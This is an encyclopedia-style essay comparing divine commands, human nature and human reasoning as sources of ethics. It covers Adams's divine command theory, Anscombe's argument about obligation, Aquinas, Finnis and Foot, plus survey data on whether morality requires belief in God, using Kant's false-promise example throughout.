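# Divine command, nature and human reasoning as sources of ethics

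## What it means for ethics to have a source

A source of ethics is whatever makes moral claims true or binding, or shows people what those claims are. The three main candidates in the history of the subject are the commands of God, nature (especially human nature) and human reasoning. "Ethics" and "morality" come from the Greek and Latin words for custom and are more or less interchangeable in everyday use, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religion and Morality* (2006).

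The dispute over the sources of ethics is old, and it does not divide neatly into believers and unbelievers. In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius wrote that people would have obligations even if there were no God, though he considered that unthinkable. Thomas Hobbes and Samuel Pufendorf, who followed him in much else, disagreed, arguing that moral conduct, however useful, does not oblige anyone until a sovereign authority makes it law. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, traces the modern debate about the foundations of morality to that disagreement.

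A small case from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) is enough to show how the proposed sources of ethics differ. A man in distress needs to borrow money. He knows that he will not pay it back, and that nobody will lend him anything unless he firmly promises to repay by a fixed date. He considers promising anyway, but he has enough conscience to ask whether that would be wrong.

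Kant separates the question of whether a false promise to repay a loan is wrong from the question of whether it is prudent. It may well be imprudent, since losing people's trust can leave the borrower worse off than being short of money. But a borrower who stays honest only for that reason has no objection to a lie he could get away with. The moral question is whether the promise is wrong even when it is safe. Ordinarily, hardly anyone doubts that it is wrong, though some people waver if the borrower's need is desperate enough. People disagree about what makes it wrong and how anyone knows that it is.

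### Content, authority and knowledge

"What makes it wrong?" combines several questions. One is about content, or what morality requires, which in this case is that the man not make the promise. Another is about authority, or why the requirement binds him, since he needs the money and may well ask why he should care. A third is about knowledge, or how he or anyone else finds out what the requirement is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* treats similar questions separately: where moral facts come from, how they set a standard for behaviour, and how people learn about them.

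Authority is the hardest of these to understand, because it is easy to mistake an explanation of why people follow a rule for a reason to follow it. Korsgaard's example is Bernard Mandeville, the satirist who wrote that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. Even if that history were correct, a borrower who believed it would lose his reason to be honest, because he would hardly give up something he badly wants just to suit a politician. He needs a justification of morality's claim on him, and Korsgaard calls the demand for one "the normative question".

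A source can supply any one of these without the other two. For Hobbes and Pufendorf, God, or a sovereign with godlike powers, supplies only authority. On their view, reason already shows which rules make life together possible, but without a legislator people might follow those rules only for their own benefit, as they follow a doctor's prescriptions. Korsgaard illustrates the idea with a logic course. She can give any philosophy student excellent reasons to study logic, but only students in her own department have to, because the department can refuse them a degree. The department may have good reasons for the requirement, and students can take the course simply because it is required, not out of fear.

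According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002), John Duns Scotus, Francisco Suárez and John Locke held that human nature settles, wholly or in part, what the moral law requires, but that the law is binding only because of a further command of God. If reason discovers this law, as is usually held, then the law's content, its authority and our knowledge of it each have a different source.

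Suppose that God is a source only of ethical knowledge, and forbids adultery because it is already wrong. The prohibition would then show that adultery is wrong without making it wrong, as a good thermometer shows a fever without causing it. Morgan points out in *Can We Have Ethics without Religion?* that the prohibition would still be worth heeding, since an all-knowing God foresees consequences that people miss.

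So a person who says "I get my morality from the Bible" may mean any of three things, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

### The three proposals

Divine command theory is the view that acts are morally obligatory because God commands them or, in a variant, because God wills them. In the Hebrew Bible, the commands begin in the first chapter of Genesis and include the Ten Commandments; some lists count 613. On this view, a borrower who deceives a lender does wrong because God has forbidden that kind of deceit. A believer who thinks only that God forbids all wrong acts, and no others, has not yet taken a position on whether those acts are wrong because God forbids them or God forbids them because they are wrong.

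Divine command theory is also much narrower than religion. Buddhists do not believe in a permanent god who made and sustains the universe, and Daoists speak of the Dao, a fundamental order in things that gives no commands. Both traditions still teach a great deal about how to live. A religious code is the set of rules that a religious tradition teaches, whether or not its followers regard them as commands of a god.

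Natural law theory holds that basic moral principles follow from human nature and its goods, and that reason can know them. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose version is the model for the others, named life, procreation, knowledge, society and reasonable conduct among these goods. He also counted lying among the acts that are always wrong. A natural law theorist can therefore object to the borrower's promise as an offence against something people need to live well. Some appeals to nature rest on a looser idea, that the natural world has an order or harmony which people should follow or preserve. The two ideas are separable, since someone may care a great deal about human flourishing without seeing the natural world as something to imitate.

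Others look to human deliberation, in which people reason, alone or together, about what to do and which principles to accept. Nearly everyone gives reasoning some part in finding out what is right, if only in interpreting a scripture, but some make the stronger claim that moral truth comes from reasoning. Constructivism is the view that moral truths are the results of a suitable procedure of reasoning, and that there are no independent moral facts for the procedure to discover. As Korsgaard reads him, Kant found the authority of morality in the agent's own will, because a being who can reflect on its own actions has a kind of authority over itself. Plato's *Republic* contains a related idea that is older and more practical. Glaucon argues there that people introduce rules of justice because everyone does better with peace than without it. On these views, the borrower does wrong because he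 acts on a principle that people reasoning properly could not all accept.

Many thinkers combine the three. Natural law theorists usually hold that God made the nature that reason studies, and for Aquinas the natural law is the share that rational creatures have in God's plan for all creation. Philippa Foot and some other recent writers base ethics on nature without appealing to God. The ancient Stoics held that the wise person follows nature, and that right reason follows a law common to all, which is the same as Zeus. Saadya Gaon, a Jewish theologian who died in Baghdad in 942, is well known for dividing laws into "laws of reason" and "laws of revelation", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Saadya*. With any of these writers, it helps to ask what role each source plays.

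### Grounding, metaethics and realism

When someone calls the promise wrong because it deceives the lender, the "because" expresses grounding rather than causation. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) opens with the example of truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. A quarrel over payroll deductions caused the strike, while picketing is what striking amounts to on that occasion. Picketing is only a partial ground, since people who picket a firm they do not work for are not on strike. A full ground would have to include facts about who works for whom.

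Moral explanations seem to have the same structure. In *Grounding and Normative Explanation*, Väyrynen asks whether grounding is the relation expressed by sentences such as "this act is wrong because it causes pain", which cite a plain fact to explain a moral one. Defenders of all three proposals can agree on a partial ground, that the borrower's promise is wrong partly because it deceives. They disagree about the full ground, which includes whatever else must be true for deceit to be wrong: that God forbids it, that it damages a human good, or that no sound reasoning could license it. The Euthyphro dilemma, whether God commands acts because they are right or they are right because God commands them, is a dispute about the direction of grounding.

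A person can know that an act is wrong without knowing what makes it wrong. Kant thought this was true of a borrower who is tempted to promise repayment when he knows he can't repay. The borrower needs no philosophy to see that he may not make the promise, and he can leave the question of what makes it wrong to philosophers.

Normative ethics is the study of which acts are right and which general principles cover them. One normative question is whether a false promise is permissible when a life depends on it. Metaethics is the study of what people take for granted when they debate such questions: whether there are moral facts, what sort of facts they are, and how anyone could learn them. People can often agree on the metaethics and disagree about the cases, or the reverse.

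Divine command theory has a normative and a metaethical version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) carefully distinguishes. In the normative version, there is one supreme obligation, to obey God, and every other duty follows from it together with what God has in fact commanded. The metaethical version is an account of what obligation is, for instance that being obligatory is the same as being commanded by God. It does not imply that anyone has any obligations, so an atheist could accept it, just as an atheist can accept that "sin" means an offence against God and conclude that there are no sins.

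Moral realism, in the sense that matters most for comparing the three sources, is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines it more loosely, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true; only some accounts also require independence from human thought. The difference matters here because a constructivist can be a realist in the looser sense but not in the stricter one. Two groups reject realism in both senses. Non-cognitivists think that a sentence like "he ought to keep his promise" is used to express an attitude or tell people what to do, not to report a fact. Error theorists think that it does purport to report a fact, but that there are no such facts.

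### What the public believes

Surveys rarely ask about any of this directly. The closest question with good international figures is whether people must believe in God to be good. Evans (2026) reports the latest answers, from 25 countries, in *In the U.S. and other countries, fewer people now say it’s necessary*. The Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and another 3,605 in the United States in late March. In the questionnaire, published in the Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026), respondents chose which of two statements came closer to their own view, that people must believe in God to "be moral and have good values" or that they can do so without believing.

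The share of people who chose "necessary" ranged from 10% in Sweden to 99% in Indonesia, with majorities in eight of the 25 countries. Selected results appear below, beside the share of adults who believe in God, which comes from separate surveys in 2024 (2023 for the United States).

| Country | Belief in God is necessary to be moral (%) | Believe in God (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 99 | 100 |
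| Kenya | 94 | 100 |
| India | 85 | 97 |
| Nigeria | 77 | 100 |
| Mexico | 53 | 94 |
| Argentina | 44 | 90 |
| United States | 31 | 78 |
| Poland | 16 | 83 |
| Sweden | 10 | 33 |

The two columns are correlated, though far from perfectly. Poland has about the same share of believers as the United States, but half the share of people who think that morality requires belief.

The share choosing "necessary" in the United States has fallen, though unevenly. Pew has asked the question 18 times since 2002, ten times by telephone and eight times online. The telephone figure was 47% in March 2002, 58% that summer and 39% in September 2019. The online figure fell from 42% in 2014 to 31% in 2025, with most of the drop before 2018. A 2014 comparison found no major difference between the two methods on this question, so the long decline is probably real. The eleven-point jump within 2002 is a reason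 not to rely on any one survey.

The share has mostly fallen elsewhere too. Between 2022 and 2025 it fell in 11 countries, including Germany, where it dropped from 37% to 21%. It also fell in Nigeria, where almost everyone believes in God, from 93% in 2019 to 77%. It rose only in India and Indonesia.

These figures are about who can be moral, but people often read them as being about what grounds morality. A divine command theorist can consistently choose "not necessary". If God has forbidden false promises, the prohibition applies to an atheist borrower as much as a devout one, and an atheist who refuses to make such a promise has done what God requires. Someone who thinks that right and wrong have nothing to do with God can choose "necessary" because they cynically believe that people behave badly unless they fear a judge.

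Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, asked 50 Princeton undergraduates how they justified their ethical views, allowing more than one answer. They also measured how objective the students took ethics to be, by asking whether particular moral statements were true, false or matters of opinion, and whether a person who disagreed must be mistaken. As predicted, students who appealed to a divine being treated ethics as more objective. Unexpectedly, so did students who appealed to the needs of society. Fifty students at one American university are weak evidence about the public, and the result is not comparable with Pew's. It does suggest that people who give quite different accounts of where morality comes from can be equally sure that a person who disagrees with them is wrong.

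## Divine command: the case for grounding duty in God's will

Theologians defended divine command theory for centuries before academic philosophers took it up. Many of them thought it followed from God's nature, because no outside law could bind a being with no superior.

### Ash'arite and medieval Christian versions

Abu al-Hasan al-Ash'ari, a Muslim theologian from Basra who died in about 935, argues in his *Kitab al-Luma'* that people do evil when they overstep a limit that someone with authority has set for them. Nobody has authority over God, so nothing God does can be evil. He holds that lying is evil only because God has declared it evil, and that it would be good if God declared it good. The Ash'arites, the school named after him, defended this view against the Mu'tazilites, who thought that people can recognise some acts as evil by reason alone.

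Al-Ghazali, an Ash'arite who died in 1111, also defined an obligatory act as one that will bring a person serious harm if they leave it undone. He concluded that there are no duties before revelation, because the gravest harms come in the next life and people learn of those only through revelation. He also concluded that God has no duties, because nothing can harm God.

In Christian Europe, John Duns Scotus (d. 1308) gave God's choice a narrower scope. The philosopher John Hare defends Scotus's version in *Can We Be Good With God?* (2002). It relies on the traditional division of the Ten Commandments into duties to God and duties to other people. God has to direct people towards loving God, so that duty could not have been otherwise. The duties to other people are the route God has chosen to bring people to their final destination, union with God, but God could have chosen another.

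William of Ockham, a generation later, wrote that the acts we call theft and adultery would be obligatory if God commanded them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory*, Robert Adams, a leading modern defender of the theory, takes this as only a logical possibility, which Ockham never expected God to realise. Many scholars also deny that Ockham made the moral law depend on God's will alone. Kwasniewski (2004), in *William of Ockham and the Metaphysical Roots of Natural Law*, cites a proposal that Ockham's ethics has three principles: right reason, love of God above all things and obedience to God's commands. It is hard to say which of the three comes first.

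All these theologians wrote for people who already believed in God. A modern defender also has to explain what unbelievers are talking about when they call something wrong.

### Adams's theory: from meaning to identity

Adams first answered that question in 1973, with an account of what "wrong" means to some Jewish and Christian believers. He limited it to them because an atheist who calls cruelty wrong does not mean that God forbids it. To these believers, he proposed, the word means "contrary to God's commands" and also expresses opposition to the act. The two parts of this meaning could conflict. If God commanded cruelty for its own sake, disobedience would be contrary to God's commands, but Adams would not oppose it or call it wrong. Believers avoid the conflict because they trust that God is loving. Adams thought that if they lost that trust, their concept of wrongness would break down.

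Adams (1979), in *Divine Command Metaethics Modified Again*, gave up this account. Jeffrey Stout had objected that believers hold many firm convictions about wrongness that do not refer to God, and that these would keep the word "wrong" meaningful even in such a crisis. Adams largely agreed. He also saw that a believer with a shaky faith could accept divine command theory while being much surer that cruelty is wrong than of anything about God's commands, which suggested that the theory was not about the meaning of "wrong". The change also avoided the awkward consequence that believers and atheists mean different things by "wrong", and so partly talk past each other when they argue over whether an act is wrong.

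The new theory takes its model from chemistry. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, visitors from space arrive with a clear, tasteless liquid that dissolves salt and sugar, but a laboratory finds that it is not H2O. The liquid is therefore not water, and Putnam thought the same answer would have been correct in 1750, when nobody knew any chemical formulas. Speakers then understood the word "water" without knowing what water was, because they used it for whatever had the same nature as the stuff they had been calling water. Chemists discovered that nature later.

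Adams treats "wrong" in a similar way. Competent users of the word know that wrongness is a property of actions, that people generally oppose acts they think wrong, and that some acts, such as torturing children for fun, are clear examples. Together these points describe a role, and wrongness is whatever property best fills it. Adams lists five conditions and argues that, given typical Christian beliefs, being contrary to the commands of a loving God meets them all.

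| What the role requires | How a loving God's commands meet it |
|---|---|
| Acts have the property whatever anyone thinks | Whether an act breaks a command does not depend on human opinion |
| Most of the important acts that people think wrong have it | Christians believe that all wrong acts, and no others, break God's commands |
| It helps to explain why people think those acts wrong | God made human moral faculties to reflect the commands |
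| Understanding it gives people more reason to oppose the acts | Devotion to God, or fear of God, makes disobedience a very weighty matter |
| It involves a standard more sacred than any human will | Believers see God's commands in that way |

Adams concludes that wrongness is identical with this property. If so, the identity holds necessarily, since a thing can't be a different thing in another possible world. But nobody could discover it by reflecting on the word "wrong", just as nobody could have discovered that water is H2O by reflecting on the word "water".

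The formula includes "loving" because of this necessity. If wrongness were simply disobedience to God, it would be wrong to disobey even a God who commanded cruelty for its own sake, and Adams refuses to accept that.

Adams's theory also seems to imply that nothing is wrong if there is no loving God. He softens this implication by saying that if no such God exists, the theological part of his theory is false, and wrongness is whatever other property best fills the role. For readers who still find the result paradoxical, he describes a variant in which wrongness may have a different nature in different possible worlds, though in this one it consists in disobeying God.

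The comparison with water shows that a theory of what wrongness is can be true even if it is no part of what people mean by the word. But it gives no reason to choose God's commands over a rival candidate, and Adams admits that the concept of wrongness is equally compatible with the view that wrong acts are those that fail to maximise human happiness. Chemists could settle what water is in a laboratory, but Adams says that no fully objective procedure exists for choosing the best theory of wrongness, and that he relies partly on his own sense of which acts are wrong and how much a property matters to him.

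Philip Quinn, another defender, held instead that God's will causes obligations to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that this leaves God without real authority. When someone has authority over us, their command is itself a reason to act. If a command merely causes a duty, then the reason to act is the duty, and the command only explains how the duty arose. Adams's identity claim avoids this problem because, on that view, the duty consists in the command.

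### Four things the theory claims to explain

The general case for divine command theory is that it makes sense of features of morality that both believers and unbelievers recognise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses four of these features.

Moral facts have the power to give people reasons, called normativity, which makes these facts seem unlike any fact of physics or biology. J. L. Mackie, an atheist, and George Mavrodes, a theist, agreed that this power makes sense if God exists but not otherwise. Philosophers who place moral properties outside nature have struggled to say what those properties are or how anyone detects them. Divine command theorists answer that moral properties are relations to the commands of a person, God, who also made human beings able to recognise those properties.

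Morality is also impartial. Henry Sidgwick described its standpoint as "the point of view of the Universe", but the universe doesn't have a point of view. Secular philosophers have imagined figures who could hold this standpoint, such as Adam Smith's impartial spectator. Theists believe that God is a real being who loves everyone impartially.

Many people think that moral demands override all others, so that it is never reasonable to do wrong. Sidgwick found it hard to see why duty should always override self-interest when the two conflict. God could ensure that they never conflict in the end, for instance by rewarding good people after death. Critics object that hope of reward is an immature motive. This is a fair criticism of the motive, but a defender can reply that God's arrangements make it reasonable to do right without having to be anyone's main reason for doing it.

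The fourth feature is the content of moral rules. They concern respecting others or serving their interests, so a rule about how to clasp one's hands could hardly be a basic principle of morality. One would expect moral rules to have this content if they came from a being who loves its creatures.

Only the first of these explanations relies much on commands. The others explain impartiality and content by God's love, and overridingness by God's power, so a theist who rejects divine command theory could accept most of this. The argument for commands in particular depends on what is special about obligation.

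### Why obligation needs a demand

Adams applies the theory only to what he calls "the obligation family": right, wrong, ought and duty. Quinn at first extended it to every moral property but later accepted the restriction. In *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods*, Adams (2002) argues that excellence, the goodness that makes something worthy of love or admiration, consists in resembling God. He makes no such claim about mere usefulness. God has the role that Plato gave to the Form of the Good, the perfect standard that good things imperfectly reflect. Kindness would therefore be good even if God had never commanded anyone to be kind.

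Obligation goes beyond goodness because a person *has to* do what is obligatory. Giving a stranger a kidney might be splendid, but most people don't think they have to do it. An obligation is also not simply whatever there is most reason to do. As Baggett summarises the point in *Robert Adams, Finite and Infinite Goods*, there is a large difference between doing something irrational and doing something wrong. A person who does wrong without an excuse deserves blame.

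Adams (1987), in *Divine Commands and the Social Nature of Obligation*, traces this "having to" to relationships. People feel that they have to do something when someone they value, and who values them, requires it. Guilt, too, seems to consist largely in being estranged from someone, and to depend less on the harm done. If Adams offends a friend and they fall out, the friend's forgiveness ends his guilt, but learning that the quarrel did the friend good only lightens it. John Rawls thought that guilt in the strict sense comes from breaking a principle one accepts. Adams replies that if nobody could be understandably angry, the fitting response is shame, not guilt.

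Adams thinks it matters that someone actually makes the demand. Many secular theories appeal to what an ideal observer or community *would* require, but he doubts that this has a definite answer or that people care much about it. He has the same doubts about what a merely imaginary God would command. A loving God might have laid down different rules about euthanasia, for example, so "what a loving God would command" does not determine a single set of duties.

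Human demands are real, but they make a poor foundation for morality. Adolf Eichmann had a duty, in a purely sociological sense, to arrange the transport of Jews to extermination camps, since his superiors required it and would have been angry if he had refused, but that duty had no moral force. Sometimes, too, no community demands what it should. Adams therefore looks for a demander who is real, good enough and always makes the demands that matter, and concludes that only God qualifies.

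This is the most distinctive argument for divine command theory, and its weakest step is the claim that guilt always involves another person. Someone who breaks a promise to a dead friend may feel something very like guilt, even though nobody is left to be angry or to forgive. Adams can say that the broken promise offends God, but an unbeliever has no reason to describe the case that way.

### Commands or unexpressed will

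Adams thinks that people have no obligation to do what God wants unless God has told them to do it. One of his reasons is that this leaves room for acts that are good but not required, which God wants but doesn't command. Another is that in human relationships, duties arise only when someone makes a demand. He also thinks it would be unfair to blame people for failing to guess another's unspoken wishes, even God's.

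The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out replies for those who think that God's will is enough to create a duty. They can distinguish what God intends people to do from what God would merely prefer, and say that only the intentions create duties. They can also point to marriage, where a husband who leaves his wife to empty the dishwasher alone can't excuse himself by saying that she never told him to help.

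The same entry describes a case meant to separate the two views. Mary's community has no practice of commanding. People there can tell her what they think and want, but they have no way in their language to order her to do anything. God informs her that he intends her to act in a certain way. Mary can have a duty to act that way if God's will is enough to create one, but not if duties require commands.

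Most people will probably feel that Mary has a duty, or at least that her grammar shouldn't excuse her. But the case is less damaging to Adams than to a stricter theorist, because his 1987 paper allows that a demand may be "an expectation more subtly communicated". On that reading, God has made a demand on Mary by telling her what he intends. The remaining dispute is whether God's will creates duties when nobody can know it, and there the charge of unfairness seems right.

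Those who ground duty in God's commands rather than his will object that nothing can happen against the will of an all-powerful God, so if duties came from his will, nobody could violate them. The usual answer, which goes back to Aquinas, is that God wills some things considered in themselves, such as that everyone be saved, but does not will them when he takes into account all the circumstances, including people's free refusals. On this view, only the first kind of willing creates duties, and people can act against it.

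### Anscombe's argument and Lowder's reply

In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe argues more boldly that moral obligation makes little sense without a divine lawgiver. "Ought" has an ordinary use, as when someone says that a machine ought to have oil because it will run badly without it. According to Anscombe, the word gained a special moral sense when people came to equate it with "is bound" or "is required to", in the way that a law binds. Cantrell explains that this kind of "ought" depends on a law requiring the act, not on whether the act is desirable or needed. This made sense to Jews, Stoics and Christians, who believed in a divine lawgiver. Later philosophers kept using the word in this sense without the lawgiver. Anscombe compares them to people who still call each other "criminal" after abolishing and forgetting criminal law and the courts.

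Anscombe, herself a Catholic, advised philosophers to give up the moral "ought" and study the virtues, as Aristotle had. Others have used her point to support divine command theory. First Things' *Divine Authority* reviews one such attempt, *God and Moral Obligation* by the philosopher C. Stephen Evans, who keeps both the idea of obligation and the lawgiver.

James Sterba brought together recent papers on both sides in *Is an Ethics without God Possible?*, a special issue of the journal *Religions*. In one of them, *Is Divine Law Indispensable to Moral Obligation?*, Lowder (2025) makes eight objections to Anscombe. Some question whether her argument is intelligible, some allege inconsistencies, and others hold that its claims are improbable. Lowder adds that Anscombe's own remedy has the defects she finds in secular ethics, and concludes that obligation is coherent without God.

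The journal also published the reviewers' comments on a draft in which Lowder used an example from the philosopher Erik Wielenberg. In the example, Wielenberg could prevent the torture of a baby by lifting a finger. He would be obligated to lift it, and would face a sanction, overwhelming guilt, if he did not. One reviewer replied that guilt is not really a penalty. The example is still persuasive, since hardly anyone would ask about a lawgiver before agreeing that he must lift the finger. But Anscombe had foreseen this kind of appeal. In her story, a philosopher who came across the leftover word "criminal" might well suppose that a special feeling gave it its meaning. One would expect a strong feeling of obligation whether the concept is sound or a relic.

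Anscombe's history is more vulnerable. *The philosophy and history of the moral 'ought'* contends that she misread the medieval Scholastics on obligation, and that her claims therefore give no reason to abandon the concept. Grotius is also an awkward case for her, since he thought obligations would survive without God but lived in a thoroughly Christian society. Alan Donagan argued against her that human reason can grasp the content of a divine law without referring to God. This reply is weaker, because her question is about what makes the law binding. Stephen Darwall has tried to answer that question with a secular account of obligation, which Stern examines in *Divine Commands and Secular Demands*.

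Adams's later theory does not depend on Anscombe being right, because it holds that believers and atheists share one concept of wrongness, which atheists use without confusion. If Lowder's conclusion is correct, Evans loses a premise, but this does not affect Adams's claim about which property best fills the role of wrongness.

### The false promise

Kant's example of a borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan shows how the theory works. Promising is a human practice, and it creates obligations in the sociological sense even without God. The lender expects the money and will be angry if it does not arrive. Adams does not think this is enough to make the false promise morally wrong, since Eichmann's superiors also had expectations of him. He holds that the promise is wrong because a loving God forbids it. Adams thinks that God upholds most of the obligations that human institutions define,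 and a loving God would have a clear reason to uphold this one. As Adams (1993) points out, people could hardly communicate or make plans together without a shared disapproval of dishonesty.

The theory also applies to a lie the borrower could get away with. If nobody finds him out, the lender may never be angry, but the borrower has still defied God, who required honesty of him and knows what he did. This would be true even if everyone in his town admired a clever swindle.

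An opponent will say that the lender's claim is enough without God. Wielenberg argued in 2022 that obligation doesn't require divine commands, using the example of a man who ought to leave a bar because he promised his wife he would come home. Baggett, in *Mailbag*, agrees that the man has a real obligation but doubts that it is independent of God's commands. A stronger reply is that some promises, such as a promise to help with a murder, don't bind anyone, so something has to distinguish them from promises that do. Adams thinks that God's commands make this distinction. Wielenberg could answer that the harm to the victim is enough to explain it.

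Under this theory, whether the borrower may lie if his need is desperate depends on what God has commanded, and Adams leaves that question to a separate theory of revelation. Such a theory might rely on the text of the Bible, the teaching authority of the Catholic Church, the Quakers' "inner light", or the moral feelings of people in general, including those who don't believe in God.

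## Nature: the case for human nature and natural harmony as guides

Appeals to human nature and appeals to the order of the natural world as a whole can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a village lies beside a marsh where mosquitoes breed and spread malaria. Someone who starts from human nature has an obvious reason to drain the marsh, because people need their health, but someone who starts from the order of the whole has a reason to leave it alone, because many other living things depend on it.

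### Aquinas on inclinations and goods

The classic appeal to human nature is in *The Natural Law*, one of the "questions", or short debates, that make up Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*. Aquinas begins with reasoning about what is true, which relies on some principles that people cannot prove, such as the principle that one may not affirm and deny the same thing at once. He thinks that reasoning about what to do also starts from principles that people know without proof. Everyone who acts aims at something that seems good to them, so the first of these principles is that good ought to be done and pursued, and evil avoided.

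This principle rules out very little, since a thief also pursues what seems good to him. Aquinas draws more specific guidance from his next claim, that reason naturally recognises as good whatever human beings are naturally inclined towards. Like everything else that exists, people tend to preserve themselves, so the natural law includes whatever protects human life. Like other animals, they are inclined to mate and bring up their young. As rational beings, they are also inclined to seek the truth about God and to live in society, so they should avoid ignorance and not offend the people they live with.

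Grisez (1965), in *The First Principle of Practical Reason*, argues that Aquinas thought natural law had many self-evident principles, and that the many readers who think he deduced every other rule from one axiom are mistaken. The comparison with the rule against contradiction supports Grisez, because every sound argument has to respect that rule, but nobody could deduce the rest of human knowledge from it.

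One objection is that people are also inclined to cheat and hurt each other. Aquinas replies that inclinations belong to the natural law only so far as reason regulates them, and that the inclination most proper to human beings is to act according to reason. So an act is not natural in his sense just because people often feel like doing it.

Aquinas also thinks that rules become less reliable as they become more specific. The duty to act reasonably implies that people should return property left with them for safekeeping. This is usually right, but not if the owner wants it back to attack one's country. People can also be wrong about quite basic rules if passion or bad habits have corrupted their reason. His example is Julius Caesar's report that the Germans once saw nothing wrong with banditry.

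All this makes the theory more plausible but less definite. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, Finnis (2011) agrees with a critic that Aquinas never explains how specific moral rules connect to the self-evident principles.

### Finnis's seven goods

In 1980, John Finnis, a legal philosopher at Oxford, published his own attempt to supply the connection. He denies that natural law theorists have to infer people's duties from a study of human nature. He thinks such an inference would be invalid, because it would derive an "ought" from an "is", and that Aquinas never made it.

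Curiosity illustrates Finnis's view. A curious person feels the urge to find things out and, in feeling it, understands that knowledge is worth having. They don't infer this from the fact that they have the urge. He describes this as experiencing one's nature from the inside.

He arrives at seven basic goods by reflecting in this way: life (which includes health), knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Practical reasonableness is the good of applying intelligence to one's own choices and character. He uses "religion" to mean a concern with whatever may lie behind the order of the world, so even an atheist who thinks seriously about the question takes some part in it.

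Finnis attaches no importance to his list having exactly seven goods. He treats having children as part of the good of life, but NLNRAC's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory* lists marriage as a separate good. It describes the school that Finnis founded with Grisez and Joseph Boyle.

Cruelty is not on the list, though the urge to be cruel may be as common as curiosity. According to Finnis, cruelty, unlike curiosity, needs explaining. Perhaps a bully dominates other people to feel real to himself, in which case he is pursuing freedom and self-determination in a distorted way. Without some such explanation, his behaviour is baffling.

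Pleasure is missing too. To explain why, Finnis borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a machine could give a person any experiences they liked, but they would have to spend their whole life floating in a tank. Finnis thinks a sensible person would refuse, because people want to do things and have real friends, not just feel as if they did.

These arguments are persuasive up to a point, but they appeal to the reader's own judgement. Finnis admits that inference and proof are no use here and that the proper way to put the case is to ask "is a good, in itself, don't you think?", so he has little to offer a reader who answers no.

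Finnis holds that none of the seven goods is objectively more important than the others, since each can reasonably seem the most important when a person concentrates on it. A drowning man, for example, cares about life and a scholar about knowledge. The goods become a morality only with a further set of requirements on how people pursue them. One is that nobody should arbitrarily prefer some people to others. Another is that people should respect every basic good in every act, which rules out deliberately attacking one good for the sake of another. Kant's borrower breaks the first requirement with his false promise, since he puts his own need before the lender's claim only because the need is his.

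### Foot on natural goodness

Philippa Foot (1920–2010), a British philosopher and an atheist, wanted to base ethics on facts about how human beings live. She told Baggini in *The Natural* that the films and photographs of the Nazi camps that came out at the end of the war led her to work on ethics. She could not accept that the Nazis merely had a different attitude from other people and were not mistaken about anything.

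Philippa Foot's theory starts from an odd feature of the way people talk about living things, which her student Michael Thompson had noticed. Some statements about living things describe a species, not a number of individuals. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), she gives the example that humans have 32 teeth. This doesn't mean that all or even most humans have 32 teeth, since very few have a full set, but it means more than that some do.

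Lott (2018), in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, uses the example of the Asian elephant, which has four legs. This would still be true if every living Asian elephant had lost a leg to disease. If Annie is an Asian elephant with three legs, it follows that she is missing one and is to that extent defective.

Not every departure from the usual pattern is a defect. Foot compares the peacock's tail with a small patch of blue on a blue tit. A peacock needs a colourful tail to find a mate, so one with a dull tail is defective. As far as she knows, the blue patch has no such role, and a blue tit without it would merely be unusual. To tell whether a missing feature is a defect, then, one has to know whether it plays a part in how members of the species feed, defend themselves or reproduce.

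The same applies to behaviour. Deer escape from predators by running and hedgehogs do not, so a hedgehog that ran away would be defective, and so would a deer that tried to make itself small. A defective animal may still survive by luck. In another of Foot's examples, the swiftest deer runs ahead of the herd into a hunter's trap, but swiftness is still a good quality in a deer. These judgements do not depend on anyone's feelings about deer or hedgehogs.

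Foot thinks that judgements about human character have the same logic as judgements about animals, so judging a person's temperance is like judging a deer's swiftness. Human beings need certain qualities of will, just as owls need good night vision. Animals with an unlimited supply of alcohol might drink themselves to death, but people can understand what drink does to them and control the urge. In Foot's view, people therefore need temperance, and a person without it is defective.

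Foot does not, however, think the human good consists in surviving and having offspring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she considers the inability to have children a defect in a human being, but not the choice to have none. People act on their own ideas of what is good, which gives them ways of living well that no other species has.

### The false promise as a defect

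How this applies to the borrower depends on what promises do in human life. Foot follows Anscombe, who stressed the importance of people being able to bind one another's will. Human beings get much of what they need by relying on what others will do later, and promises make that possible. Someone who is prepared to make false promises lacks a disposition that human beings need for living together, so his will is defective, much as the fleeing hedgehog's instincts are.

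The argument holds even if the lie is never found out. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.4.3, "The Good Promise-Keeper"* recounts Foot's example of an anthropologist who promised a Malayan man never to photograph him and later had a chance to take a valuable picture in secret. Foot held that he would have acted badly if he had taken it, because a promise binds even when breaking it would do no harm. She did not think that such obligations were absolute, though. In her view a soldier in enemy hands may lie to save himself, so she could allow that desperate need might sometimes excuse the borrower. Aquinas could not allow this exception, because he held that lying is always wrong.

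The borrower might admit that he is a defective human being and ask why he should care. In 1972 Foot had argued that a person who rejects morality need not be irrational. She changed her mind because her friend Warren Quinn asked what would be so important about rationality if it could be rational to do despicable things.

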